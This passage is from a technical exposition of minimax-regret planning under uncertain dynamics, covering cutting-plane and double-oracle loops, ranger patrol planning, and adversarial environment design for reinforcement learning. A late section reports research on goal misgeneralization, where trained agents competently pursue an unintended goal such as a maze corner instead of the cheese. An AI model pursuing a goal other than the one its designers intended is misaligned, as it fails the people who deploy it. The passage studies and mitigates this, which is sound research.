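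| Steps per block | Randomising allowed | Policy selected | Maximum regret (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | direct road | 1.2 |
| 1 | yes | direct road 5/11, each bridge 3/11 | 9/11, or about 0.82 |
| 2 | no | either bridge | 1 |
| 2 | yes | direct road 5/17, each bridge 6/17 | 12/17, or about 0.71 |

The last row is the minimax-regret policy found earlier by linear programming.

For longer journeys, Rigter and colleagues prove that multiplying the block length *n* by a whole number never raises the lowest upper bound on maximum regret that the planner can achieve. The bound for *n* = 2 is therefore no higher than for *n* = 1, but the result doesn't cover going from *n* = 2 to *n* = 3, because 3 is not a multiple of 2. The policy's true maximum regret could still rise, since the result applies only to the bound. The proof also lets the plan within a block depend on the full history,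 whereas the algorithm uses only the state where the block began, the current state and the number of steps taken within the block.

Longer blocks take more computation. Each update at each state requires solving a mixed-integer program whose size is proportional to |*A*|*mnb*^*n*, for |*A*| actions, *m* models and *b* possible next states per action. The solving time can be exponential in that size. The size does not depend on the total number of states, because the program includes only states the planner can reach within *n* steps.

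Rigter and colleagues shrink the program by removing every action that is optimal in none of the listed models. They found that this saved time without significantly worsening the results, but it can remove a good compromise, such as the action worth 8 under both models in the earlier example.

### Experiments on patients, rescue maps and ocean currents

Rigter and colleagues tested the method in three domains. In all of them the uncertainty at different states is linked, so the experiments did not depend on the withdrawn claim.

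- The medical problems have 20 health levels, seven days and three treatments. The models represent patients who respond differently, and the cost depends only on the patient's health on the last day. There were 250 random problems with 15 models each.
- The rescue problems are grid maps on which the planner knows only the regions where swamps and obstacles may be. There were 25 random problems for each map size, again with 15 models each.
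- In the glider problems, an underwater vehicle crosses part of the Norwegian Sea at an unknown time between 6 am and 6 pm. The 12 models are hourly forecasts of the currents on 1 May 2020. Strong currents in shallow water carry an extra cost. There were 25 random problems for each size.

The group selected the medical and rescue models using the greedy entropy rule of Ahmed and colleagues. It compared the recursion with five other methods: cumulative myopic regret (extended to blocks), maximin planning, the deterministic mixed-integer program, the optimal policy for the averaged model, and the best policy among those optimal for a single model. Each method had to finish within an average of 600 seconds.

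The group measured each policy's maximum regret on the listed models and on 100 new ones. It then divided each result by the worst method's result on the same problem, so the worst method scores 1. The table gives average scores for the methods that finished at every problem size.

| Method | Medical, listed | Medical, new | Rescue, listed | Rescue, new | Glider, listed | Glider, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
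| recursion, *n* = 1 | 0.596 | 0.674 | 0.576 | 0.601 | 0.590 | 0.715 |
| recursion, *n* = 2 | 0.538 | 0.636 | 0.340 | 0.410 | 0.537 | 0.679 |
| recursion, *n* = 3 | 0.497 | 0.625 | 0.297 | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.652 |
| recursion, *n* = 1, randomised | 0.529 | 0.574 | 0.353 | 0.389 | 0.557 | 0.680 |
| myopic regret, *n* = 1 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.840 | 0.826 | 0.813 | 0.849 |
| myopic regret, *n* = 3 | 0.880 | 0.852 | 0.521 | 0.528 | 0.696 | 0.757 |
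| best of the three simpler baselines | 0.557 | 0.677 | 0.578 | 0.626 | 0.566 | 0.688 |

The simpler baselines in the last row are maximin planning, the averaged model and the best single-model policy. On the listed models, the deterministic recursion with *n* = 1 did no better than the best of these, apart from a negligible difference on the rescue maps. The recursion's advantage came from using longer blocks or randomising. Lengthening the blocks from one step to three roughly halved its score on the rescue maps and reduced it less elsewhere.

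In the medical domain, the average computing time rose from 5 seconds with *n* = 1 to 21 seconds with *n* = 2 and 78 seconds with *n* = 3. Rigter and colleagues recommend longer deterministic blocks rather than randomising, because randomised blocks scale poorly. In the medical domain, however, randomising at *n* = 1 took under 5 seconds and gave the best results on new patients, significantly better than the deterministic three-step method.

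Myopic regret did worst in the medical domain, where every cost comes on the last day. The mixed-integer program gave good policies on small rescue and glider problems but was too slow for larger ones, and it never finished a medical problem in time. With longer blocks, the recursion had lower regret than this program, even though the program finds the best memoryless deterministic policy. It can do so because a plan within a block can depend on the time step, which gives it a limited form of memory.

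The new medical and rescue models came from the same random generators as the listed ones. For the glider, the group interpolated between the 12 forecasts and added 2% noise to the currents. These tests show that the policies carry over to similar models, but they are weak evidence about dynamics chosen by an adversary. In the glider domain, the three-step recursion's lead over the best simpler baseline could be due to chance even on these mild variations (*p* = 0.09).

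Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with the three-step version of the recursive method. Rigter identifies the mixed-integer program inside each block as the main obstacle to solving larger problems. One suggestion is to use reinforcement learning to estimate the optimal values for several settings of an unknown parameter, such as the friction between a robot and the ground. The planner would then train one policy to keep the largest shortfall small at each step. Rigter acknowledges that this would again let the parameter change between steps.

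## Adding the worst dynamics found, one at a time

The driver with three routes could find the best mixture from a list of three models, in each of which exactly one route was clear. Those models were easy to guess. In a larger problem, the planner can build the list by looking for the weaknesses of its own policies:

1. Find the policy with the smallest maximum regret over the current list. That regret is a lower bound on the minimax regret for the whole admissible set.
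2. Search the whole set for the dynamics that give this policy the most regret. That regret is an upper bound.
3. Stop if the bounds agree or differ by less than a chosen tolerance. Otherwise, add the new dynamics to the list and return to step 1.

The lower bound never falls as the list grows. The upper bound depends on the current policy and can rise or fall, so the planner keeps the best policy found so far.

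### The delivery problem, round by round

Suppose the driver starts with dynamics (*q*₀, *q*₁, *q*₂) = (0, 1, 1), where the direct road is clear and both bridges are blocked.

| Round | Model added | Best mixture (road, bridge 1, bridge 2) | Lower bound | Worst dynamics for the mixture | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | (1, 1, 0) | 1.2 |
| 2 | (1, 1, 0) | 5/11, 0, 6/11 | 0.545 | (1, 0, 1) | 1.091 |
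| 3 | (1, 0, 1) | 5/17, 6/17, 6/17 | 0.706 | any of the three listed | 0.706 |

In round 1, the direct road has no regret under the only listed model. The provider responds by blocking that road and clearing bridge 2, so the driver loses 1.2 hours.

In round 2, bridge 1 is blocked in both listed models, so the driver doesn't use it. Taking the road with probability *y* gives a regret of 1 − *y* under the first model and 1.2*y* under the second. Both equal 6/11 of an hour at *y* = 5/11. The provider then blocks the two routes the driver uses and clears bridge 1, which doubles the regret to 12/11.

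Adding the third model gives the list solved earlier by linear programming, so the bounds meet at 12/17 of an hour. The provider's least favourable prior puts probability 7/17 on (0, 1, 1) and 5/17 on each of the other two models.

A maximin driver would never take the road. Delay is worst when all three routes are blocked, and a driver who takes the road with probability *y* then loses 1 + 0.2*y* hours on average. No matter how the maximin driver divides the trips between the bridges, the maximum regret is 1 hour, at (0, 1, 1). The minimax-regret mixture has a worst-case delay about 3.5 minutes longer, but its maximum regret is almost 18 minutes lower.

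Ties can change how many rounds the run takes. After round 1, (1, 0, 0) is just as bad for the road as (1, 1, 0). If the search returns (1, 0, 0), the driver splits the bridge trips evenly, and the search next finds (1, 1, 0), the run takes four rounds. The lower bound goes from 0 to 0.545, stays there for a round, and ends at 0.706. The current policy's maximum regret goes from 1.2 to 0.818, up to 1.091, and down to 0.706.

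### How many dynamics are enough

Three models are enough for any problem of this kind with three routes. The driver can choose only two of the route probabilities freely, because the three must sum to 1, and the number of models needed is at most one more than the number of free probabilities.

This is a case of the reduction theorem for linear programs with infinitely many constraints, which *A method for pricing American options using semi-infinite linear programming* (2011) applies to finance. If such a program has *n* variables, at most *n* of the constraints are needed to determine its optimal value. The driver's three variables are the two free weights and the regret level *t*.

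The possible mixtures form a triangle. For any regret level slightly below the minimax regret, the mixtures that stay within that level for a given model form a convex region of the triangle. No mixture stays within it for every model, so the regions have no point in common. By Helly's theorem, some three of the regions have no common point, so no mixture stays within that level for all three corresponding models. Because the admissible set is compact, letting the level approach the minimax regret gives three models on which every mixture's worst regret is at least the minimax regret.

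As in the scenario approach, the number of models needed does not depend on the number of unknown probabilities, but a planner who mixes 100 complete policies may need 100 models.

The theorem guarantees only that a short list exists, and the loop may add other models before it finds the right ones, as it did with (1, 0, 0). The theorem also requires regret to be convex in the planner's variables, which is true for mixtures of complete plans but generally not for memoryless policies.

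### Why the loop stops

The planner minimises *t* subject to *R*(π, *u*) ≤ *t* for every *u* in the admissible set. A problem with finitely many variables and infinitely many constraints is called a semi-infinite program. *Convex semi-infinite programming algorithms with inexact separation oracles* (Oustry and Cerulli, 2023) describes the classical algorithm of Blankenship and Falk, which adds the most violated constraint in each round. For convex problems, this algorithm is the same as Kelley's cutting-plane method.

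The delivery problem shows why the loop must stop if the tolerance is positive, say 0.1 hours. Whenever the loop continues, the current mixture's regret is more than 0.1 hours above the lower bound under the new dynamics, but no higher than the lower bound under any listed model. Changing each blockage probability by at most *r* changes the regret by at most 2.2*r* hours, so the new dynamics must differ from every listed model by more than 1/22 in at least one probability.

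If we divide the cube of dynamics into 22³ = 10,648 small cubes with sides of 1/22, no small cube can contain two listed models, so the loop stops within 10,648 rounds. The same argument works whenever the admissible set is compact and regret varies continuously with the policy and the dynamics. With a tolerance of zero, the loop may approach the answer without ever stopping.

This argument works with any dynamics whose regret exceeds the lower bound by more than the tolerance, even if they are not the worst. *A cutting surface algorithm for semi-infinite convex programming* (2013) likewise requires only that the search find some violated constraint whenever one is violated by more than the tolerance. A planner can therefore use a quick search at first and a thorough one at the end. *Uncovering expert objectives in production planning via inverse optimization* (2026) applies the same loop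 to an industrial problem and needs an exact search only in the final rounds.

The bound of 10,648 rounds is very pessimistic, and Oustry and Cerulli prove a better one under stronger conditions. The constraints must be linear in the planner's variables, some choice must satisfy them all with room to spare, and the objective must be strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere. After *k* rounds, the lower bound is then within

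$$\frac{C}{(1-\delta)^2\,(k+2)}$$

of the true optimum, where δ is the relative error of the search and *C* is a constant for the problem. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many rounds, and a search with a relative error of one half makes the bound four times as large as an exact search would.

The regret problem does not meet the last condition because its objective, *t*, has no curvature. The planner could add a small quadratic term, as *Minimal-time nonlinear control via semi-infinite programming* (2023) does, but that would slightly change the problem.

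### When both sides build lists

In the delivery run, the driver could choose any mixture of the three routes in every round. A planner with too many policies to list in full can build up a partial list of them, just as it does for the dynamics. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) introduced this method, called the double oracle algorithm. In the paper's example, a robot has to cross a hall without being seen by hidden sensors. An opponent placing two sensors among 100 possible positions has 4,950 placements to choose from, each with its own costs for the robot.

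The algorithm keeps a short list of strategies for each side and solves the small game limited to those strategies. It then adds to each list that side's best reply to the other side's mixture. On the robot problem, McMahan and colleagues found that their algorithms were at least ten times faster than solving the full linear program. They minimised worst-case cost, but the method works for any two-player zero-sum game, including one where the payoff is regret.

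The value of the small game is no longer a lower bound, because the planner's list may lack a good policy. If the driver's list starts with only the direct road, the game values in successive rounds are 0, 1.2, 0.545, 1 and 0.706. A valid lower bound is the average regret of the planner's best reply, among all policies, to the provider's mixture.

Adam, Horčík and colleagues (2020) prove in *Double Oracle Algorithm for Computing Equilibria in Continuous Games* that the method also works with infinitely many actions, as long as the sets of actions are compact and the payoff is continuous. With a positive tolerance, it stops after finitely many rounds and returns a mixture of finitely many actions for each side. The gap between the bounds tends to zero but can widen from one round to the next. In one of their examples, the algorithm found a mixture of just four actions from a continuous range.

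Uncertain dynamics make the planner's best reply harder to find. If only the costs vary, the planner can average them over the opponent's mixture and solve an ordinary MDP. Averaging the dynamics can give the wrong values, as in the example with two gates, so the planner has to find one policy that performs well on average across separate models.

### Uncertain rewards

In 2009, Regan and Boutilier used the loop for MDPs with known dynamics and uncertain rewards. A policy's value is then linear in its action frequencies **f**, so step 1 is a linear program over all policies:

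$$\min_{\mathbf f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbf r_i\cdot\mathbf g_i-\mathbf r_i\cdot\mathbf f\le t\ \text{ for every listed } i.$$

Here **r**ᵢ is a listed reward function and **g**ᵢ contains the action frequencies of its optimal policy. In a model with 10 states and five actions, **f** has 50 entries and must satisfy 10 equations, which leaves 40 degrees of freedom. At most 41 reward functions are therefore needed, even though a set of independent intervals for the 50 rewards has 2⁵⁰ corners.

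For step 2, Regan and Boutilier used the mixed-integer program described earlier. They tested the loop on 20 random MDPs of this size, with a discount factor of 0.95. The loop converged within seconds after adding relatively few constraints, and the gap between the bounds shrank fastest at the start. Solving the mixed-integer program took most of the time, and that time grew faster than the number of states, so the exact method was practical only for small MDPs.

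The faster version lets the 0–1 variables take fractional values. Over 100 runs, its average error in minimax regret was well under 10% and did not grow with the size of the MDP. Regan and Boutilier then used it to allocate computing resources between two servers, a problem with 90 states and 10 actions. Each calculation took less than three seconds.

Speed mattered because the loop was used to decide what to ask a user about the rewards, and it ran again after each answer. The user said whether one reward was above a certain value, which narrowed the admissible set. In the random MDPs, the maximum regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per unknown reward. In the server problem, it was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered about 12% of the 900 state-action pairs.

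Regan and Boutilier's 2010 version, which searches a list of nondominated policies, can handle larger models by using an incomplete list. They report that 500 policies brought the relative error in minimax regret below 2% for random MDPs with 256 states and six reward parameters. With those policies, the loop took less than 0.4 seconds on average, but generating them beforehand took up to two hours.

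### Ranger patrols and reinforcement learning

*Robust Reinforcement Learning Under Minimax Regret for Green Security* (Xu, Perrault and colleagues, 2021) applied the double oracle method to anti-poaching patrols, where the dynamics are uncertain. Its algorithm, MIRROR, decides how rangers should divide limited effort among the one-kilometre squares of a park in each period so that the park has as much wildlife as possible at the end.

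The group based its model of poachers on seven years of records from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda, including 138,000 GPS points from patrols. More patrolling in a square was followed by less poaching there, whether the group compared months, quarters or years. It was also followed by more poaching in neighbouring squares, which suggests that some poachers moved. Because patrols affect later poaching, the rangers have to plan several periods ahead. Each square's attractiveness to poachers is unknown, so a park with 100 squares has 100 uncertain parameters.

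Both sides of MIRROR use reinforcement learning. The planner's side trains a patrol policy against the provider's current mixture of parameter settings. The provider's side searches for settings that give the planner's mixture high regret. It has to train a benchmark policy at the same time, because changing the settings also changes the best patrol. MIRROR alternates between updating the settings, updating the benchmark policy and updating both together. It then uses linear programming to solve the small game between the list of patrol policies and the list of settings.

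This training doesn't always find the best policy. Xu and colleagues noticed that a policy trained for one setting sometimes did worse in that setting than a policy trained for a different one. So in each round, MIRROR also makes several slightly altered copies of the new setting and trains a policy for each. It adds all of these policies to the planner's list, where any of them may turn out to be a better reply or benchmark.

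The group compared MIRROR with four baselines in a simulator built from the park data:

- a policy trained for the midpoint of every parameter's range
- a random policy
- robust adversarial reinforcement learning with the maximin criterion
- a version of that method whose adversary maximises regret.

Averaged over 30 trials per setting, MIRROR had the lowest maximum regret in every test. The tests varied the number of periods (5 to 10), the number of squares (25 to 100), the patrol budget, the width of the parameter ranges, the strength of deterrence and the initial distribution of wildlife. With more periods, the baselines' regret rose considerably but MIRROR's rose only slightly. Xu and colleagues consider 5 to 15 hours of computing a month reasonable, because rangers typically plan once a month.

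The ranking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the group measured regret on the lists of policies and settings that the algorithm had built. MIRROR starts with the baselines on its list and seeks the mixture with the smallest maximum regret over such lists, so a baseline had little chance of beating it. The size of MIRROR's lead, and its growth with the number of periods, are more informative. Every method's true maximum regret may also be higher than measured, because the lists can lack both the worst settings and the best benchmarks.

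Xu and colleagues prove that MIRROR comes within any chosen positive tolerance of the minimax regret after finitely many rounds. The proof assumes exact best replies, which reinforcement learning does not guarantee, and they stopped every run after at most 10 rounds. The theorem therefore supports the design of the algorithm but does not guarantee that the patrol policies from the experiments are within a given tolerance of the minimax regret.

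### Stopping too early

The most serious failure occurs when the search misses the worst dynamics. In round 2 of the delivery problem, the driver takes the road with probability 5/11 and bridge 2 with probability 6/11. Suppose the search uses the direct road as its benchmark and gets stuck at (0, 1, 1). The regret there is 0.545 hours, the same as the lower bound, so the loop stops.

The driver now believes that the policy's maximum regret is 0.545 hours, but it is 1.091. No policy can achieve 0.545, since the minimax regret is 0.706. The upper bound is therefore false, though the lower bound is still correct.

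You can't detect the error from the run alone, because the bounds meet just as they would after a correct search. It becomes apparent only if a different search finds higher regret for the final policy. For example, a search that started from bridge 1 as the benchmark would lead to (1, 0, 1) and restart the loop.

A better search, which Oustry and Cerulli assume, returns both the worst dynamics it has found and a proven upper limit on the true maximum regret. The planner can use that limit as its upper bound. A poor search then leaves a gap between the upper and lower bounds instead of making them falsely appear to meet.

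For uncertain rewards, the planner can get such a ceiling by adding the calculated regret to the error limit described earlier for an incomplete list of benchmarks. Regan and Boutilier tested this in 2011 on a system that prompts people with dementia through everyday tasks. With a fixed list of benchmarks, the ceiling stopped falling after about 40 questions, at 18% of its initial value. When, between questions, the program replaced benchmarks that had become irrelevant, the ceiling reached zero after about 60 questions.

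In the double oracle method, the lower bound can also be wrong. If the planner's side misses its best reply to the provider's mixture, the average regret it reports is too high. The planner should therefore treat both bounds as estimates when both sides use reinforcement learning. If the solver in step 1 runs out of time, as Lutz and colleagues' solver did on the larger rescue problem, the planner should use the lower bound the solver has proved, not its best policy's regret on the list, which may also be too high.

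### Slow progress and near-duplicates

Even with exact searches, the loop can take a very long time. In *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, Zhang and Sandholm (2024) construct games in which the double oracle method needs exponentially many rounds, though they note that it usually needs only tens or hundreds, even in huge games.

In one of them, each player picks a whole number from 0 to *n* − 1. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The only equilibrium is for both players to pick *n* − 1. But if the highest number on either list is *m*, the best reply is never higher than *m* + 1, so the lists climb by at most one per round. When the players choose their numbers as strings of 20 binary digits, *n* is about a million, and a run from random starting numbers can take hundreds of thousands of rounds. A moderate tolerance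 does not help, because the bounds stay far apart until the lists are close to *n* − 1.

These games are not regret problems, so they do not show that slow runs are common in planning. A planner can recognise a slow run because the gap stays wide while the loop keeps adding new dynamics. The current policy is still usable, and its maximum regret is known if the searches are exact.

Near-duplicates are more likely when the worst dynamics lie between the corners. Suppose a planner mixes two plans with regrets 1 − (1 − θ)² and 1 − θ², where θ is unknown and lies between 0 and 1. Regret is measured against a benchmark that may use other plans. If the planner chooses the first plan with probability *y*, the worst case is θ = *y*, with a regret of 1 − *y*(1 − *y*). This maximum regret is smallest at *y* = 0.5, where it is 0.75.

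Starting from θ = 0.1, the loop adds 1, 0.55, 0.325, 0.438, 0.494 and 0.522. The later values are close to 0.5, and the lower bound rises only from 0.730 to 0.741, 0.747 and 0.7497. In a larger problem, this pattern means that step 1 is getting slower with little benefit, particularly if it uses a mixed-integer program that grows with every model. A positive tolerance ends the run sooner, and with a tolerance of 0.01, this run could stop at a lower bound of 0.747.

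The planner can also shorten the list by dropping models that have zero weight in the provider's mixture. Oustry and Cerulli prove that this is safe when the objective is strongly convex, but in the regret problem it can make the loop repeat forever. Suppose the driver's list contains (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The best mixture again uses the road and bridge 2, and the solver may give the third model zero weight. The driver then drops it and adds (1, 0, 1), the worst dynamics for that mixture. In the next round the bridges swap roles, so the driver may drop (1, 0, 1) and add (1, 1, 0) again. These two models can keep replacing each other indefinitely, while the bounds stay at 0.545 and 1.091. The driver can prevent this by dropping models only after the lower bound has risen.

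## Training against a learned environment generator

MIRROR used reinforcement learning for both players, but it still exactly solved the game between its lists of policies and settings. In larger environments, even a long list covers only a small fraction of the possible policies or settings. There are more than 10⁴³ ways to place up to 50 walls in a 13-by-13 maze, and an agent that sees only nearby squares needs a policy that chooses an action for every history of observations. For such problems, researchers train a neural network as the planner and use a second network, or a search procedure, as the provider. They call this unsupervised environment design and each setting a level.

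### A second agent in place of the optimum

True regret requires the best policy for each level, which is usually unknown. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced it with the score of a second agent. Their method, PAIRED, repeats four steps:

1. A generator network places the start, the goal and up to 50 walls.
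2. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, each attempt the maze several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Training adjusts the generator and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

The protagonist is the planner. Agents score higher when they reach the goal quickly, so the generator scores highest with an easy maze that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails. As the protagonist improves, the generator has to build harder mazes.

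Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone, and if the generator and antagonist cannot gain by changing theirs together. The delivery problem shows why the second condition is necessary. Suppose the protagonist and antagonist both always take the direct road, and the generator always clears that road and blocks both bridges. Neither driver can find a better route. The generator cannot gain either, because two drivers on the same route always have the same delay. The estimated regret is zero, but the protagonist's maximum regret is 1.2 hours.

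Without the second condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a weak guarantee if the antagonist performs poorly.

A weak antagonist also makes the regret estimate too low during training. Suppose the direct road and bridge 1 are blocked, bridge 2 is clear, and the protagonist takes the road. The true regret is 1.2 hours. If the antagonist takes bridge 1, the estimate is only 0.2 hours, so the generator gets little reward for producing this level again.

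Using the antagonist's best attempt can instead overestimate regret when outcomes are random. If every route is blocked half the time, a driver who takes a bridge has no regret. But the antagonist will probably have at least one trip without delay, which gives an estimated regret of half an hour.

Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by using whichever agent in a small population did best. Both versions they tested did worse than ordinary PAIRED, perhaps because the generator no longer had a fixed antagonist to coordinate with. A more direct solution is to train a new agent to near-optimal performance on each level. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this takes a lot of compute, so a planner with limited compute must choose between estimating regret accurately and checking many levels.

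### Levels that no policy can solve

A simpler generator would minimise the agent's score, which it could do in a maze by walling off the goal. Every policy would then score zero, and the agent would learn nothing. A generator that maximises regret is not rewarded for such a maze, because the antagonist also scores zero.

Dennis and colleagues compared the two kinds of generator with domain randomisation, which uses random levels. They tested the agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts by each of five trained agents.

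| Test maze | Random levels | Score-minimising generator | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 0% solved | 10% | 40% |
| Maze | 0% solved | 0% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, though its agents still failed most attempts. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the score-minimising adversary reached full strength, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

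In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found that in most runs with a score-minimising adversary, about 80% of the mazes it kept for training were unsolvable, compared with at most 18% of randomly generated mazes.

Regret has a further advantage when success and failure are clearly distinct. Suppose some policy succeeds on every solvable level, and the gap between success and failure scores is wider than the range of scores within either group. Dennis and colleagues prove that a minimax-regret policy then also succeeds on every solvable level. A policy that fails on a solvable level has regret at least as large as the gap there, while a policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret smaller than the gap on all levels.

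In one example, a policy scores 75 on each of five levels. Five other policies each score 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, which is different for each policy. These five have a higher average score, 80 compared with 75, but each has a maximum regret of 100, compared with 25 for the first policy. This comparison assumes that the planner picks a single policy. If it chooses among the five at random with equal probability, its expected regret is only 20 on every level, although it scores 0 one time in five.

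### Buffers of high-regret levels

A learned generator is difficult to train, because it places dozens of objects before it receives any reward. Prioritised level replay (PLR) avoids this by drawing random levels, estimating the agent's regret on each, and keeping those with the highest estimates in a buffer. In the robust version of PLR, the agent trains only on levels from the buffer. A later method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels in the buffer and keeps the changed versions if their estimated regret is high. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that buffer methods have generally outperformed learned generators.

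The buffer is a finite subset of the admissible set, and its contents change during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used buffers of 4,096 levels. Unlike the exact loop, which keeps the dynamics it has found, a buffer drops a level once the agent handles it well. If later training makes the agent worse at that level again, the method detects this only if it draws or creates a similar one.

Most buffer methods have no antagonist, so they commonly estimate regret as the highest score any attempt has achieved on the level minus the agent's current average or predicted score. This estimate works poorly on the hardest levels. If a maze is solvable but no attempt has succeeded, the highest score is zero and so is the estimated regret, even though the true regret is close to its maximum.

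### When training stalls

An agent can end up badly trained even with perfect regret estimates. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give an example with two T-shaped mazes that the agent cannot tell apart, where the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for going the wrong way. The best it can do is flip a coin, which earns 0 on average and has a regret of 1 in both mazes.

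The other levels are ordinary mazes that give a reward of at most 0.9, so a policy that fails to reach the goal has a regret of at most 0.9 there. An agent that turns left or right with equal probability in the T-mazes and wanders aimlessly everywhere else therefore achieves minimax regret. A regret-maximising generator will produce only T-mazes from then on, so the agent gets no more practice on the ordinary mazes, where it could still improve.

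Beukman and colleagues call this regret stagnation and address it by solving a series of games. The first is the usual minimax-regret game. In each later game, the planner fixes its behaviour in every history that can occur on the levels the provider has already used, and minimises maximum regret over the remaining levels, until none remain. They prove that every policy in the series keeps the original minimax-regret guarantee, and that no step raises the largest regret on the levels still to be used. In the example, the agent keeps flipping a coin in the T-mazes but learns to solve the other levels.

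Their algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several buffers. It fills the first as PLR does, then rejects new levels that look the same to the agent as levels in earlier buffers. They compared ReMiDi with PLR, giving both methods exact regret values and training each ten times.

In one test, the agent had to pull the correct one of 64 levers. It could see which lever was correct on some levels, but on others the answer was hidden and the rewards were ten times larger. Guessing at random has a regret of about 19.7 on the hidden levels, while regret on the visible levels is at most 2. PLR therefore trained almost entirely on hidden levels, and its agent failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi's agent guessed as well as PLR's on the hidden levels and was always right on the visible ones.

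ReMiDi also solved more ordinary test mazes after training that included T-mazes. On four simulated walking robots, its average scores ranged from 193 to 344, while PLR's ranged from −50 to 126.

The group designed these tests to cause stagnation, and acknowledges that stagnation has not been a major problem on earlier benchmarks. Inaccurate regret estimates may have helped hide it. ReMiDi also needs to know which histories are possible on each level. The group could compute this exactly in its tests, but doing so may be impractical elsewhere.

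### Rare levels that reveal the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to address goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. In their main example, a mouse learns to find cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that goes to the corner gets almost as much reward as one that goes to the cheese. The two strategies differ only in levels where the cheese is somewhere else, which the group calls distinguishing levels.

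Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after deployment. All returns lie between 0 and 1, and a policy that is optimal for the wrong goal can lose more than *C* on a distinguishing level. If α is at most ε and training finds a policy within ε of the best average return, that policy may pursue the wrong goal on every level. It would then lose at most α of average return in training, but could lose more than β*C* after deployment.

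By the second theorem, a policy whose maximum regret is within ε of the minimum has an average return within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels after deployment. This holds because the policy can see the whole level, so a single policy can be optimal on every level and minimax regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every level, and therefore on average over any mix.

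The group extends this guarantee to less ideal training:

- If the adversary's choice always comes within η of the policy's maximum regret, the loss after deployment is at most ε + η.
- If training stops at an approximate equilibrium, where the agent could gain at most ε and the adversary at most δ, the loss is at most ε + δ.
- If the agent cannot see the whole level, the loss is at most ε + *g*, where *g* is the minimax regret minus the smallest average regret possible on the deployment levels.

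The last term can make the guarantee worthless. If the admissible set includes the T-mazes but only ordinary mazes occur after deployment, *g* is 1, but no ordinary maze gives a reward above 0.9.

The theorems use the same ε for both kinds of training, but keeping regret below ε on every level is much harder than keeping the average loss below ε. The experiments test whether current methods can do it. The group used three maze environments:

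- **Cheese in the Corner**, described above.
- **Cheese on a Dish**, where the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place and the wrong goal is to reach the dish.
- **Keys and Chests**, where the mouse needs a key to open each chest. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that values keys for their own sake wastes time.

The group varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, with comparison runs at 0% and 100%. They trained agents on random levels, with robust PLR, and with ACCEL. They estimated regret using either the highest score seen on a level or the true optimum, which they computed with a graph algorithm.

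Agents trained on random levels pursued the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. These agents did well on ordinary levels and often reached the wrong goal on distinguishing ones, so they had not simply failed to learn. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method generalised correctly when distinguishing levels made up 1% of training, and some did so at lower shares. The regret-based methods' buffers contained far more distinguishing levels than random sampling would have produced. ACCEL with the true optimum was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested.

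Regret-based runs took nearly twice as long for the same number of training steps. But in Cheese on a Dish, even 1.5 billion steps on random levels were less effective at the lowest shares than 200 million steps with most regret-based methods.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it used the highest score seen as its estimate of the optimum. With only three chests on a distinguishing level, the mouse rarely achieved a high score by chance, so ACCEL underestimated the optimum and filled its buffer with the wrong levels. It succeeded in the same environment when it had the true optimum, which strongly suggests that the regret estimate caused the failure.

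The methods also failed when distinguishing levels were too rare for the search to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL could copy and alter distinguishing levels but could not turn ordinary levels into distinguishing ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let it move the cheese freely, it prevented misgeneralization even if the original training levels included no distinguishing ones. For this approach to work, the designer must know which features to vary, and the reward must be correct on the unusual levels too.

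### Better estimates and larger mazes

Mead and colleagues developed a regret estimate that depends less on lucky successes. Suppose the agent's estimated score is 0.3 at the start of a maze. In one attempt it reaches a square where its estimated score is 0.8, then moves away. If the maze is deterministic and both estimates are correct, the agent could repeat its moves to that square and then follow its usual policy. Ignoring discounting, the best possible score is therefore at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5, even if it never reached the goal in that attempt.

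In practice, a neural network predicts the expected scores and may overestimate them. When it does, the estimate is no longer a valid lower bound and can be high for an unsolvable maze. The group therefore sets the estimate to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This removes unsolvable levels, but also solvable ones that the agent has not yet solved.

The group tested the estimate on mazes where a locked door sometimes blocks the only route and the agent has to find a key first. Few random mazes have this feature. PLR did extremely poorly with two older regret estimates but was the best of the existing methods with the new one.

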